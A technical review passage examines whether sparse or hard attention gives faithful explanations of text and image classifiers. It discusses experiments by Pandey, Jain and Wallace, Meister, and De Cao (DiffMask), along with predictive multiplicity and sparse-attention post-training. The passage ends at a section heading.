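Each example is a mosaic of nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and that class is the label. The other eight show unrelated things such as cats or ships. A focus network scores each photograph separately, an attention function turns the scores into weights, and a classification network receives the weighted average. Training uses only the mosaics and their labels. The focus is correct if the photograph that determines the label gets the highest score.

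Pandey and colleagues first replaced the photographs with points on a plane and found three ways for a model to be accurate while attending to the wrong segment. In each case, the model reached 100% accuracy but attended to the correct segment only about 70% of the time.

A model can answer correctly while its attention weights point to a background segment, for example by elimination. Suppose the focus network scores two of the three classes above the background and the third below it. When the label is the third class, the weighted average consists mostly of background, which looks different from the other two classes. The classification network learns to give such averages the third label.

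Alternatively, the focus network may be too simple to separate the relevant segments from the background, in which case training finds a classification network that compensates for the focus network's errors. Finally, the classification network may be powerful enough to predict the label from a nearly even average of all nine segments. Training then puts little pressure on the focus network to improve on its random starting point.

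With real photographs, the researchers tried averaging either the raw pixels or the vectors from the sixth layer of the focus network. The results are averages over three runs:

| | Pixels: accuracy (%) | Correct focus (%) | Weights above 0.01 | Sixth layer: accuracy (%) | Correct focus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 4.2 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 1.9 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
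| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 1.3 | 74.5 | 86.5 |

When the model averaged pixels, sparsemax improved the focus by almost 12 points and didn't reduce accuracy. Pandey and colleagues conclude that sparsity can make attention more interpretable. But the advantage disappeared when the model averaged sixth-layer vectors, and sparsemax had no advantage on the points either (77.1% correct focus, against 77.8% for softmax). Text classifiers average vectors computed by an encoder, so the sixth-layer result is probably the more relevant one for language. (Experiments on text also give reasons to doubt that sparse weights identify the influential words.)

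Hard attention passes on only one photograph, so if it chooses the wrong one, it can get the label right only by guessing. With pixels, it chose the right photograph 87.6% of the time. Guessing correctly in a third of the remaining cases would bring label accuracy to 91.8%, close to the 92.1% observed. Soft attention's label accuracy was 15 points higher than the rate at which it focused on the right photograph.

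On the points, however, hard attention reached 97.3% accuracy while focusing on the correct segment in only 12.1% of cases, about the rate of random choice among nine segments. If the model predicts from the top-scoring segment alone, as the paper describes, its accuracy at that rate couldn't exceed about 45%, because background segments carry no information about the label. At least one of the two figures must come from a different calculation, so this result is not good evidence against hard attention.

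### Whether sampling or sparsity causes the loss

On the four text classification datasets, the results suggest that sparsity barely reduces accuracy, while hard selection by sampling reduces it by up to six points. But the selectors might also lose accuracy because their classifier has less information. Only the sparse classifiers read the full text before discarding words. The selectors were also larger and less carefully tuned.

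The SPECTRA experiments by Guerreiro and Martins removed several of these differences. All the models were the same size, and sparsemax also filtered the words before a second network made the prediction. On SST, sparsemax kept 17% of the words and scored one point below the full-text model. HardKuma lost three points with 15% of the words, and the REINFORCE selector, which is the Bernoulli design, lost seven with 20%. On IMDB, sparsemax lost one point with only 2% of the words. Withholding most of the text therefore lowered scores by about one point, and sampling which words to keep, as HardKuma and REINFORCE do, lowered them further.

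The REINFORCE selector's results on IMDB varied widely between seeds even though it kept the same share of the text each time, which suggests that training was unstable. Part of the loss may also come from the fixed 20% share, which the researchers imposed only after training because the selector otherwise tended to keep everything or nothing. A standard method for reducing the noise in REINFORCE raised the average F1 score by two points on SST but lowered it by two on IMDB.

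The two selectors in Treviso and Martins's experiment also differ in how well they train. HardKuma beat the Bernoulli selector by 2.1 points on SST and 4.1 on IMDB while keeping fewer words, so lack of information can't explain the Bernoulli selector's lower scores. On Yelp the gap was 4.2 points, but HardKuma kept 33 words and the Bernoulli selector only 9, so the amount of text may explain part of the gap.

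Hard attention can be difficult to train even without sampling. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, returned to the image mosaics and computed the hard-attention loss exactly, as a weighted sum over all the segments:

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_j a_j \log p(y \mid x_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight on segment $j$, and $p(y \mid x_j)$ is the probability of the true label $y$ given that segment alone. At the start of training the weights are nearly equal, so with five segments, about 80% of the loss comes from background photographs, which don't contain the label. The classification network therefore learns slowly, and the focus network gets little training signal. Soft attention avoids this because its average always contains some of the relevant photograph. Its weakness appears later in training, when the classification network can already classify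 a blurred average and sharpening it would do little to lower the loss.

To combine the two, Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained with soft attention first and then switched to hard attention. The last three rows use two text models for HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, and a harder image set with more classes. All methods had the same computing time:

| Accuracy (%) | Soft | Hard | Soft, then hard |
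|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaics of 5 | 75.3 | 63.3 | 76.6 |
| Mosaics of 20 | 65.2 | 42.1 | 66.0 |
| Mosaics of 5, more classes | 83.2 | 46.6 | 80.0 |
| HateXplain, plain word vectors | 51.6 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| HateXplain, self-attention | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.0 |

Starting training with soft attention recovered all of the lost accuracy in the first two rows and most of it in the third. Much of the loss on images therefore came from the early stage of training rather than from choosing a single segment. On HateXplain, hard attention lost no accuracy even without the soft start, but all the models did poorly on this three-way task, so it may not be a sensitive test.

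## Whether sparse attention weights identify the influential words

A model with sparse attention can be as accurate as one with soft attention and still give a misleading explanation. In most text classifiers, attention averages hidden states rather than the words themselves. A hidden state is the vector that an encoder computes for a position after reading the surrounding words.

Take the phrase "not very good", and suppose that each hidden state is a simple blend of the three words:

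| | Share of "not" | Share of "very" | Share of "good" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at "not" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| State at "very" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| State at "good" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

All the attention weight is on "good", but the vector that reaches the last layer is 40% "not", 20% "very" and 40% "good". A reader who looked only at the weights would miss that "not" has as much influence as "good". The influence of word $j$ is $\sum_i \alpha_i M_{ij}$, where $\alpha_i$ is the weight on state $i$ and $M_{ij}$ is the share of word $j$ in that state.

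With soft attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the three words would have influences of 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32. Sparse attention therefore removed two of the three words from the explanation but hardly changed each word's influence.

Real encoders don't blend words in fixed proportions, so researchers have to estimate each word's influence with the gradient or by erasure.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

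In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared soft attention weights with both estimates using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. On IMDB, its attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with erasure. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, without mixing in the others, τ with the gradient rose to 0.65. On 20 Newsgroups, where the task is separating hockey posts from baseball posts, it rose from about 0.1 to 0.65. This comparison is good evidence for Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the mixed hidden states caused the poor match. The encoder without mixing was about as accurate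 at classification but markedly worse at answering questions.

Their second argument was that very different weights can give the same prediction. For each text, they kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. The weights they found were often very different. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same.

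Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected their argument from alternative attention weights. A trained network computes its own weights, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several. They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions using different attention weights. On IMDB, such a model matched the original's F1 score with clearly different weights, but the weights couldn't move as far from the original as in Jain and Wallace's search.

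They also found that attention over mixed states still carries information about single words. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using fixed weights. On IMDB, it reached an F1 of 90.5% with the BiLSTM's attention weights, 88.8% with weights it learned itself and 86.3% with equal weights. With weights from a model trained to attend differently from the BiLSTM, it reached 70.0%.

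Finally, they checked whether each task needed attention by forcing the BiLSTM to weight every position equally. F1 fell by 2.3 points on IMDB, but by only 0.9 on SST and 0.8 on 20 Newsgroups. They called SST borderline and dropped 20 Newsgroups, because learned attention weights can hardly explain a model's predictions when equal weights work almost as well.

### How much the hidden states mix words

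Neither side had tested sparse attention. Meister, Lazov and colleagues tested it in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, using IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups. Of these datasets, only IMDB had clearly passed Wiegreffe and Pinter's check. They compared softmax, sparsemax and sparsegen in a BiLSTM and in a small transformer with two single-head layers.

To measure mixing, they used the gradient to estimate how strongly each word affects a given hidden state. They then took the entropy of these influences and divided it by its maximum. The result is 0 if a single word determines the state and 1 if all words affect it equally. (The state at "good" in the example above would score 0.96.) These are the averages, with standard deviations:

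| | BiLSTM, softmax | BiLSTM, sparsemax | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.09 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.75 ± 0.12 | 0.68 ± 0.12 | 0.48 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.06 |
| SST | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 0.91 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |

The IMDB reviews in this version average 179 tokens. For a text of that length, an entropy of 0.71 is what we'd get if about 40 words had equal influence and the rest had none. Even the lowest value in the table, 0.46, corresponds to about nine equally influential words in a typical newsgroup post of 115 tokens. A single non-zero weight can therefore reflect the influence of many words, whichever attention function the model uses.

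Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix words more. Their table doesn't support this. Entropy is lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, though most of the differences are smaller than one standard deviation.

### Attention compared with word importance

They next repeated Jain and Wallace's correlation test, for hidden states as well as for words. The table shows the average τ between attention weights and each measure of importance, with the softmax value first and the sparsemax value second:

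| | Hidden states, gradient | Words, gradient | Words, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.21 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.14 |
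| Transformer, SST | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

With sparsemax, the BiLSTM's attention weights match the gradient-based importance of its hidden states almost perfectly. Much of this match probably follows from the design of the attention, because a state with zero weight drops out of the average and sparsemax passes no gradient through its score, so its measured importance is also zero. In the transformer, where importance is measured by erasing hidden states, the match with sparsemax is much weaker, between 0.15 and 0.25. The claim that sparse attention identifies the influential hidden states is therefore well supported only for the BiLSTM.

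The results for words are mixed. The match with the gradient falls from 0.67 to 0.44 for the transformer on IMDB but rises from 0.25 to 0.45 for the BiLSTM on SST. Of the twelve comparisons in the last two columns, seven show a fall and five a rise. Meister and colleagues emphasise the falls. Their plot of the correlation against sparsegen's parameter $\lambda$ shows a decline as attention gets sparser, but it covers only IMDB.

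Even the falls are hard to interpret, because sparse attention produces ties. All the words with zero weight share the same rank, while their gradients almost always differ. Meister and colleagues used a version of Kendall's τ, called τ-b, that adjusts for ties, but it still can't reach 1 when only one of the two rankings has them. Its maximum is then

$$\tau_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{share of word pairs without a tie}}$$

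Suppose three words have attention weights of 1, 0 and 0 and importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weights and importances don't rank any pair of words in opposite orders, but τ-b is only 0.82 because the two zero weights are tied. If 18 of the 179 words in a review had non-zero weights, 81% of the pairs would be tied, and τ-b could be at most 0.44.

That is exactly the transformer's score on IMDB. Meister and colleagues don't report how many words had non-zero weights, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 0.67 comes from ties and how much from a worse match. The same is true of the decline in their plot. A fairer comparison would apply the same cutoff to both models, for example by counting how many of the ten words with the largest weights are also among the ten most important. The rise on SST is more informative because it occurred despite the ties.

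### A sign that contradicts its interpretation

The third test skips the attention weights and asks whether sparse attention makes the prediction depend on fewer words. Meister and colleagues computed the entropy of the words' importance for the output, which is low when a few words dominate. They then correlated this entropy with $\lambda$:

| | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
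| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

A larger $\lambda$ makes attention sparser, as their paper states and Laha and colleagues' formula for sparsegen confirms. The negative correlation between $\lambda$ and entropy therefore means that entropy falls as attention becomes sparser, so fewer words dominate the prediction. They mistakenly conclude that entropy increases.

The version published at the ACL conference in August 2021 has the same table and conclusion. A mistake in interpretation seems a more likely explanation than code that used $\lambda$ with the opposite sign. If the sign were reversed, the IMDB plot would show that sparser attention matches word importance better, but sparsemax matches it worse than softmax in three of the four IMDB comparisons.

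As printed, the numbers mildly favour sparse attention, since importance became more concentrated in all six settings. They are rank correlations, so they measure how consistent the trend is rather than how large. The paper's plot shows that the entropies stayed quite high in every model, so sparse attention didn't reduce the influential words to a short list. But there is no evidence here that it spread influence more widely.

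The experiments don't measure whether sparse attention lowers accuracy either. The paper gives baseline accuracies, which range from 79% to 91%, but doesn't list the sparse models' accuracies separately.

### Retraining a model to attend elsewhere

If each hidden state stood for its own word, a model forced to attend to other positions would lose the information it needs. Meister and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the frozen version, they copied a trained model's parameters and pushed its attention as far as possible from the original weights. In the retrained version, they trained a new model to attend as differently as possible from the original. Attention differed from the original by about the same amount in both versions, close to the maximum of the distance measure (0.67 out of 0.69 for the BiLSTM on IMDB).

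| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary model | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 90 | 76 | 90 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 82 | 76 | 82 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 91 | 78 | 91 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 89 | 71 | 87 |

The BiLSTM lost 14 points on IMDB when frozen but none when retrained, probably because a retrained encoder can move information to whatever positions receive attention. The paper's appendix attributes this ability to the frozen encoder, but a frozen encoder can't move information, so the main text's account makes more sense. The frozen result also shows that attention matters in a finished model. Jain and Wallace could change the weights without changing the prediction partly because they searched for new weights separately for each text.

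Meister and colleagues suspect that training with sparse attention has a similar effect, leading the encoder to pack information from many words into the few states that receive weight. This is plausible, but they report no such experiment with sparse attention, and the mixing they measured did not increase under sparsemax.

### Objections to the tests

All these comparisons judge attention by how well it agrees with the gradient or erasure. Jain and Wallace wrote that neither should count as ground truth, and Meister and colleagues added the same caveat, prompted by Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. The two measures can disagree sharply. For the transformer with soft attention on IMDB, attention has a correlation of 0.67 with the gradient but only 0.20 with erasure, so the choice of measure determines whether these weights seem a fairly good guide to the influential words or a poor one.

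Erasure is known to understate the importance of redundant words. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", removing either one may hardly change the prediction, so both seem unimportant. The gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to a word's vector, which may differ from the effect of removing the word.

Another objection is that there is no reason to use attention as an explanation if, at best, it would agree with the gradient. *Order in the Court* (2021) attributes this objection to Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about whether attention is faithful when measures of importance already exist. One answer is that attention may convey something those measures miss, since it beat both the gradient and erasure in Treviso and Martins's communication test, but that test is only weak evidence about what the model used.

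A more basic reply is to change the model. Jain and Wallace hoped that hard, sparse attention would be more transparent because the selected inputs are "by construction responsible for model output". This is true of models that mask words before the classifier reads them, such as Lei and colleagues' model, although the choice of words can still signal the answer. Sparsemax over hidden states masks only after the encoder has mixed information between words, so a word with zero weight can still influence the output through another word's hidden state. *Order in the Court* also lists training objectives, proposed by Tutek and Šnajder in 2020, that tie each hidden state to its own word, which would address the mixing directly.

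### Tests on larger language models

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the dispute is based largely on results from encoder models that classify text. Current language models generate text token by token and have many more layers and heads, so information from different words has more opportunities to mix.

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes attention rollout, one way to trace this mixing. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, much as the "not very good" example multiplied the attention weights by the shares in each state. With sparse matrices, the product would show which words have no route to the output through attention. But rollout assumes that attention weights are the true proportions in which a layer mixes its vectors.

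*Contribution Weights* (2026) shows that attention weights can be a very poor guide to which tokens are influential. How much a token adds to a head's output depends on its attention weight, the length of its vector and whether that vector points in the same direction as the output. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 adds less than a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1, if both vectors point the same way. In large language models, the first token of a text often receives much of the attention but contributes very little. A large weight can therefore be as misleading as a weight of zero, and sparsemax doesn't fix either problem.

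Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, report a more encouraging result. Averaging the attention weights of all heads is an unreliable guide to which earlier tokens influenced a model's output, so they removed tokens from a set of examples, measured the effects, and learned how much each head's weights should count. The resulting estimates were about as good as those from methods that remove many tokens for every new output, with much less computation. Attention weights evidently contain information about influence, but extracting it took a separate procedure, so the result is a post hoc explanation.

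Recent work on sparse attention has mostly judged it by standards other than whether the weights pick out the influential words. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) makes attention weights sparser by penalizing their entropy, but aims for plausibility. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) judges sparse attention by how simple the connections between a model's components become.

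## Why a self-explaining architecture cannot analyse a trained model

Suppose a company already uses a softmax classifier to sort complaints, and an auditor wants to know which words led it to reject one of them. The auditor could train a sparsemax classifier on the same data and read its attention weights, but they would explain the auditor's classifier rather than the company's. The argument has three steps:

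1. In a self-explaining model, the attention weights, masks or alignments come from parameters that the network learned under a constraint such as sparsity.
2. The finished model learned its parameters without that constraint, so they are different.
3. The explanation therefore shows which words the new parameters select. Only tests on the old model can show whether it relies on the same words.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states that the predictor and explanation generator in a self-explaining model usually train together, so the generator influences what the predictor learns.

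### Equal accuracy leaves room for disagreement

A new model can be as accurate as the original and still make different mistakes, so equal accuracy does not make it a fair substitute. If two classifiers each label 900 of the same 1,000 texts correctly, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. That is at most 100 + 100 = 200 texts, or 20%, which happens when they are never wrong about the same text. With two possible labels and independent errors, they would disagree on 18%.

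Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) prove in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that if the best model has an error rate of $R$ and a competitor's is at most $\epsilon$ higher, the two disagree on at most a fraction $2R + \epsilon$ of the inputs. In one of their examples, four linear classifiers each get 75 of 100 points right, and any two of them disagree on 50, the most the bound allows.

Real models usually disagree less, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Marx and colleagues also used COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, to search for linear classifiers whose predictions differed as much as possible from those of the most accurate one. A classifier that was 1% less accurate gave a different prediction for over 17% of the people. When the substitute and the original model disagree like this, an explanation taken from the substitute would justify a decision that the original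 never made.

Even a modified copy of the same model can behave differently from the original. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed language models by storing their parameters with fewer bits. Up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by no more than 2% because the switches in each direction largely cancelled out. Answers were most likely to change when the model had given its two best options similar probabilities. Fine-tuning a trained model towards sparse attention also produces a modified copy, so accuracy alone can't show that the copy behaves like the original.

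Two models can agree on every label for different reasons. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that closely imitated another model's predictions while using different attention weights. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) found that functionally equivalent text classifiers, trained from different random starting points, gave different rankings of the important words.

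*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compared four models that differed only in their starting parameters. For each model, it listed the quarter of the words with the highest attention-based scores. For each pair of models, it then divided the number of words in both lists by the number in at least one. The results ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, which means that two models shared roughly 50% to 60% of their top words, compared with 25% for random lists. Part of the mismatch may arise because attention-based scores are an imperfect guide to what each model used.

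### Replacing softmax without retraining

Another idea is to keep the trained model's parameters and replace only its softmax with sparsemax. Suppose three words have attention scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, and contribute one-dimensional vectors with values 1, 0 and −4. A positive output means a positive review.

| Attention function | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.449, 0.368, 0.183 | −0.28 |
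| 1.5-entmax | 0.529, 0.394, 0.077 | 0.22 |
| Sparsemax | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.60 |

Replacing softmax with sparsemax changes the label from negative to positive. The third word had the smallest weight under softmax, but its large value made it decisive, contributing 0.183 × −4 = −0.73. Sparsemax removes this contribution. The two words that still have weight therefore explain an answer that the original model didn't give.

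Retraining could restore the original output and still give a wrong explanation of it, because more than one change produces that output. If the third word's score rose to about 0.69, sparsemax would give weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the output would again be −0.28. The output would also be −0.28 if the scores stayed the same and the second word's value fell from 0 to −2.2, but the explanation would then leave out the third word and attribute the negative label to the second, which contributed nothing in the original model.

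The effect on a real transformer depends on how much the small weights matter across all its heads and layers. Bałazy and colleagues replaced softmax in a pretrained BERT, then fine-tuned the model for three to five passes over the data. On one task, the softmax model scored 84.56, while sparsemax and another sparse function both scored 68.38. The identical scores suggest that these two models may have given the same answer to every example. The researchers' own replacement, r-softmax, scored 85.54, so whether the score drops depends on which function replaces softmax.

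If changing the attention function in a trained model changes its output, the new attention weights explain a different computation from the original model's, even when the change is useful. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), for example, puts entmax into the final layers of a frozen model that relates images to text, without any training, and describes the effect as removing noise from the attention weights.

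### Dropping links to save time

Research on speed offers a much larger test of what trained models can do without. Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Sparse Frontier*, applied six methods that skip attention links to finished language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, without retraining them. The texts had 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The budget is the share of links that the model still computes, and the tolerable budget varied widely between tasks:

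| Kind of task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One question with the answer in one place | A question about one document among many | Little loss with 1/20 of the links |
| Several questions | 16 facts from different chapters of a story | Substantial loss with 1/5 to 1/10 |
| Evidence that is scattered or covers much of the text | Finding the ten most frequent words | Loss with 1/2 to 1/3 for some methods |

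Removing links hurt the models less on longer texts. With 1/20 of the links, they lost about 33% of their original score at 16,000 tokens, 26% at 32,000 and 20% at 64,000, averaged over tasks and methods. Nawrot and colleagues call sparse attention effective mainly because a large model with few links can outperform a small model with all its links using the same amount of computation, though the large model may still do worse than it did with all its links.

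*A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges* (2025) reports a better result for a finer method, which keeps exactly the highest-scoring links for each new token the model writes. Performance stayed comparable to full attention even when only a small share of the links was kept, and fine-tuning with the same restriction improved it further.

These results show that the toy example exaggerates the danger of removing small weights, at least on easy tasks. But the remaining links don't amount to an explanation. With a budget of 1/20, the last token of a 64,000-token text still attends to about 3,200 tokens in each head, far too many to read. On the single-question tasks, all six methods preserved most of the performance although they choose links in different ways, so we can't infer from good performance which links the original model relied on.

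The methods also choose links by estimating their attention scores, which aren't the same as their effects on the answer. Nawrot and colleagues say it is unknown how close these choices come to the ones that would best preserve task performance.

Removing a link can also disrupt a model even if the linked token itself contributes almost nothing, because softmax then increases the weights of the remaining tokens. If the first token has a weight of 0.8, removing it multiplies all the other weights by five. According to *SWAA* (2025), letting each token attend only to its recent neighbours severely disrupts a model trained with full attention, but keeping the links to the first few tokens stabilises it.

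### Learning a mask for a frozen model

To explain a finished model, one has to run experiments on that model. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, do this with a method called DiffMask. It borrows the masks of self-explaining classifiers but keeps the model under study frozen:

1. Run the model $f$ on the full text and store its output and its hidden states in every layer.
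2. Let a small masking network read the hidden states up to a chosen layer and decide which words to keep. It votes once per layer, and a single vote against a word is enough to remove it.
3. Replace each removed word's vector with a baseline vector $b$, which the method also learns. With $z_i$ as the mask value of word $i$, the new input is $\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\,b$.
4. Run the frozen model on the masked text and compare the two outputs.

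Training adjusts only the masking network's parameters $\phi$ and the baseline:

$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_x \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(\hat{x})\big) \le m$$

The sum counts the words that the mask keeps, and $D$ measures how far the masked output is from the original one. Lei and colleagues, and later Bastings and colleagues, trained their models to predict the correct label from few words. DiffMask's target is instead the frozen model's own output, including its mistakes, and it never uses the correct label.

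The masks come from the Hard Concrete distribution, which, like HardKuma, can produce an exact zero and still lets gradients through. Training uses Lagrangian relaxation to push the model towards the limit $m$, but this doesn't guarantee that every text stays within it. For sentiment classification, De Cao and colleagues set $m$ to 0.5, which is fairly loose because it would allow a label's probability to fall from 1 to about 0.61.

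A simpler approach would search each text for the smallest set of words that preserves the output. De Cao and colleagues argue that this suffers from hindsight bias. We may be able to drop a word once we know the answer, but the model may have used it to reach that answer. DiffMask instead uses one masking network for the whole dataset, which has to predict from the hidden states which words are unnecessary.

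### The digit-counting test

De Cao and colleagues tested this on a task where they could work out the right explanation. A small network reads up to ten digits and decides whether one given digit occurs more often than another. For the sequence 8, 3, 1, 8, 5 and the question "more 8s than 1s?", the answer is yes. An exhaustive search keeps only a single 8, because that 8 alone gives the same answer. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted both digits.

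The network's first layer processes each digit separately, together with the question, and a recurrent layer then counts. A plot of the hidden states between the two layers showed that the first layer separates the digits in the question from all others. The correct explanation at those hidden states therefore gives equal importance to every 8 and every 1, and none to the 3 and the 5.

DiffMask's average distance from this correct explanation was 0.00, on a scale where identical explanations score 0 and completely different ones 0.69. Exhaustive search and a gradient method both scored 0.27, and two methods that add noise to the input scored 0.18 and 0.24. When the masking network received only the initial digit vectors, it kept every digit, since those vectors contain no information about the question.

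DiffMask avoids the single-8 answer because its masking network processes one position at a time. The hidden state at an 8 doesn't contain information about how many other 8s there are, so the network can't learn to keep only one of them. This test suits the method well because the hidden states cleanly separate relevant from irrelevant digits. In a large language model, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance.

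### Sentiment and question answering

The sentiment experiment used a 12-layer BERT model that De Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned on SST. Its F1 score was 37.9% with the full text and 38.3% after DiffMask masked 46.3% of the input tokens. Across five random seeds, the tokens' importance scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Masking didn't reduce the F1 score, but that score doesn't measure how many individual predictions changed, and Dutta and colleagues' results suggest that the number could be substantial.

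The masks kept strongly positive and negative words through more layers than neutral ones. Punctuation, pronouns and words such as "the" were unnecessary throughout the validation set. De Cao and colleagues also tried masking hidden states instead of words. The special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text were unnecessary as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important, probably because they collect information from the rest of the sentence. This mixing also makes attention weights over hidden states hard to interpret, but DiffMask can test inputs and hidden states separately.

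The question-answering experiment used a 24-layer BERT model that finds the answer to a question in a passage. One question asks where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The passage says they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott, and also says where their opponents practised and stayed. Exhaustive search keeps only the words of the answer. DiffMask also keeps the question, the verb "practice" and the names of the other places. It drops the Santa Clara Marriott only after 13 to 16 layers, which suggests that the model needs that many layers to rule it out.

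Even with over 95% of the tokens masked, the model kept its original answer in more than 90% of cases. When that answer was wrong, the mask left the words of the correct answer unmasked about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the correct answer was still a plausible option for the model in these cases.

### Weaknesses of learned masks

Masked texts are unusual inputs for BERT, whose original training hid only about 15% of the tokens at a time and never used DiffMask's baseline vector. Such masks fail the requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that training prepare the model for the intervention. Learning the baseline reduces the disruption, but the vector is chosen to preserve the output, which doesn't make the masked text resemble BERT's training inputs.

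De Cao and colleagues claim too much when they write that a score near zero means the model doesn't use a state for its prediction. They themselves suggest that BERT can fill in missing prepositions because its original training taught it to guess hidden words, so the model may reconstruct a removed preposition and then use it.

The masking network is also a trained model and can make mistakes. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) warn in *Selective Explanations* that networks trained to produce explanations quickly can give inaccurate and misleading ones, and they propose detecting the poor explanations and correcting them with extra computation. DiffMask's results also depend on sharing the masking network and baseline across the dataset. When De Cao and colleagues trained them separately for each example, the method masked every hidden state in every layer, because it could learn a baseline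 that produced the right output by itself.

Freezing the model reduces the danger of signalling through the mask but doesn't remove it. According to *Hide&Seek* (2026), *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proved that a selector trained together with a predictor can signal through the mask whenever there are at least as many input features as labels. A frozen model can't learn such a code. However, DiffMask's masking network reads hidden states that may already contain the answer, so it could still find combinations of words and baseline vectors that happen to produce the right output.

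Jethani and colleagues evaluate explanations with a separate predictor, trained on arbitrary subsets of the input so that masked inputs are familiar to it. This predictor is again a new model, so it can show how much the selected words reveal about the label, but not how the original model used them.

### When the choice of model is still open

A self-explaining model is a sensible choice for someone who can choose which model to deploy, because its explanations describe the model that makes the decisions rather than a substitute. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) accepts that explanation after the fact may be the only option for a model that already exists, but recommends designing new models to explain themselves.

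Such a choice can reduce accuracy only slightly, as the sparsemax classifiers show. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by the company Guide Labs, makes a similar claim for a language model with eight billion parameters. The model's explanations come from a layer of human-readable concepts rather than from sparse attention. In the company's own results, its average test scores are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The model's training also included masked text, so masking a word gives it a familiar kind of input. DiffMask can't guarantee this for a model that has already been trained.

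Replacing a model doesn't explain its past decisions. If a bank switches from a credit model with softmax attention to a self-explaining one, the new attention weights can help explain decisions from that day on. A customer the old model turned down last year still needs a post hoc explanation of that model.

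## Retraining a pretrained language model to attend sparsely

Further training can make a pretrained model's attention sparse. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues continued training existing models until most of their attention links had disappeared. They aim to simplify circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. They started with GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and a LLaMA model with one billion. In 2026 they revised the paper and added OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion.

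### A gate on every link

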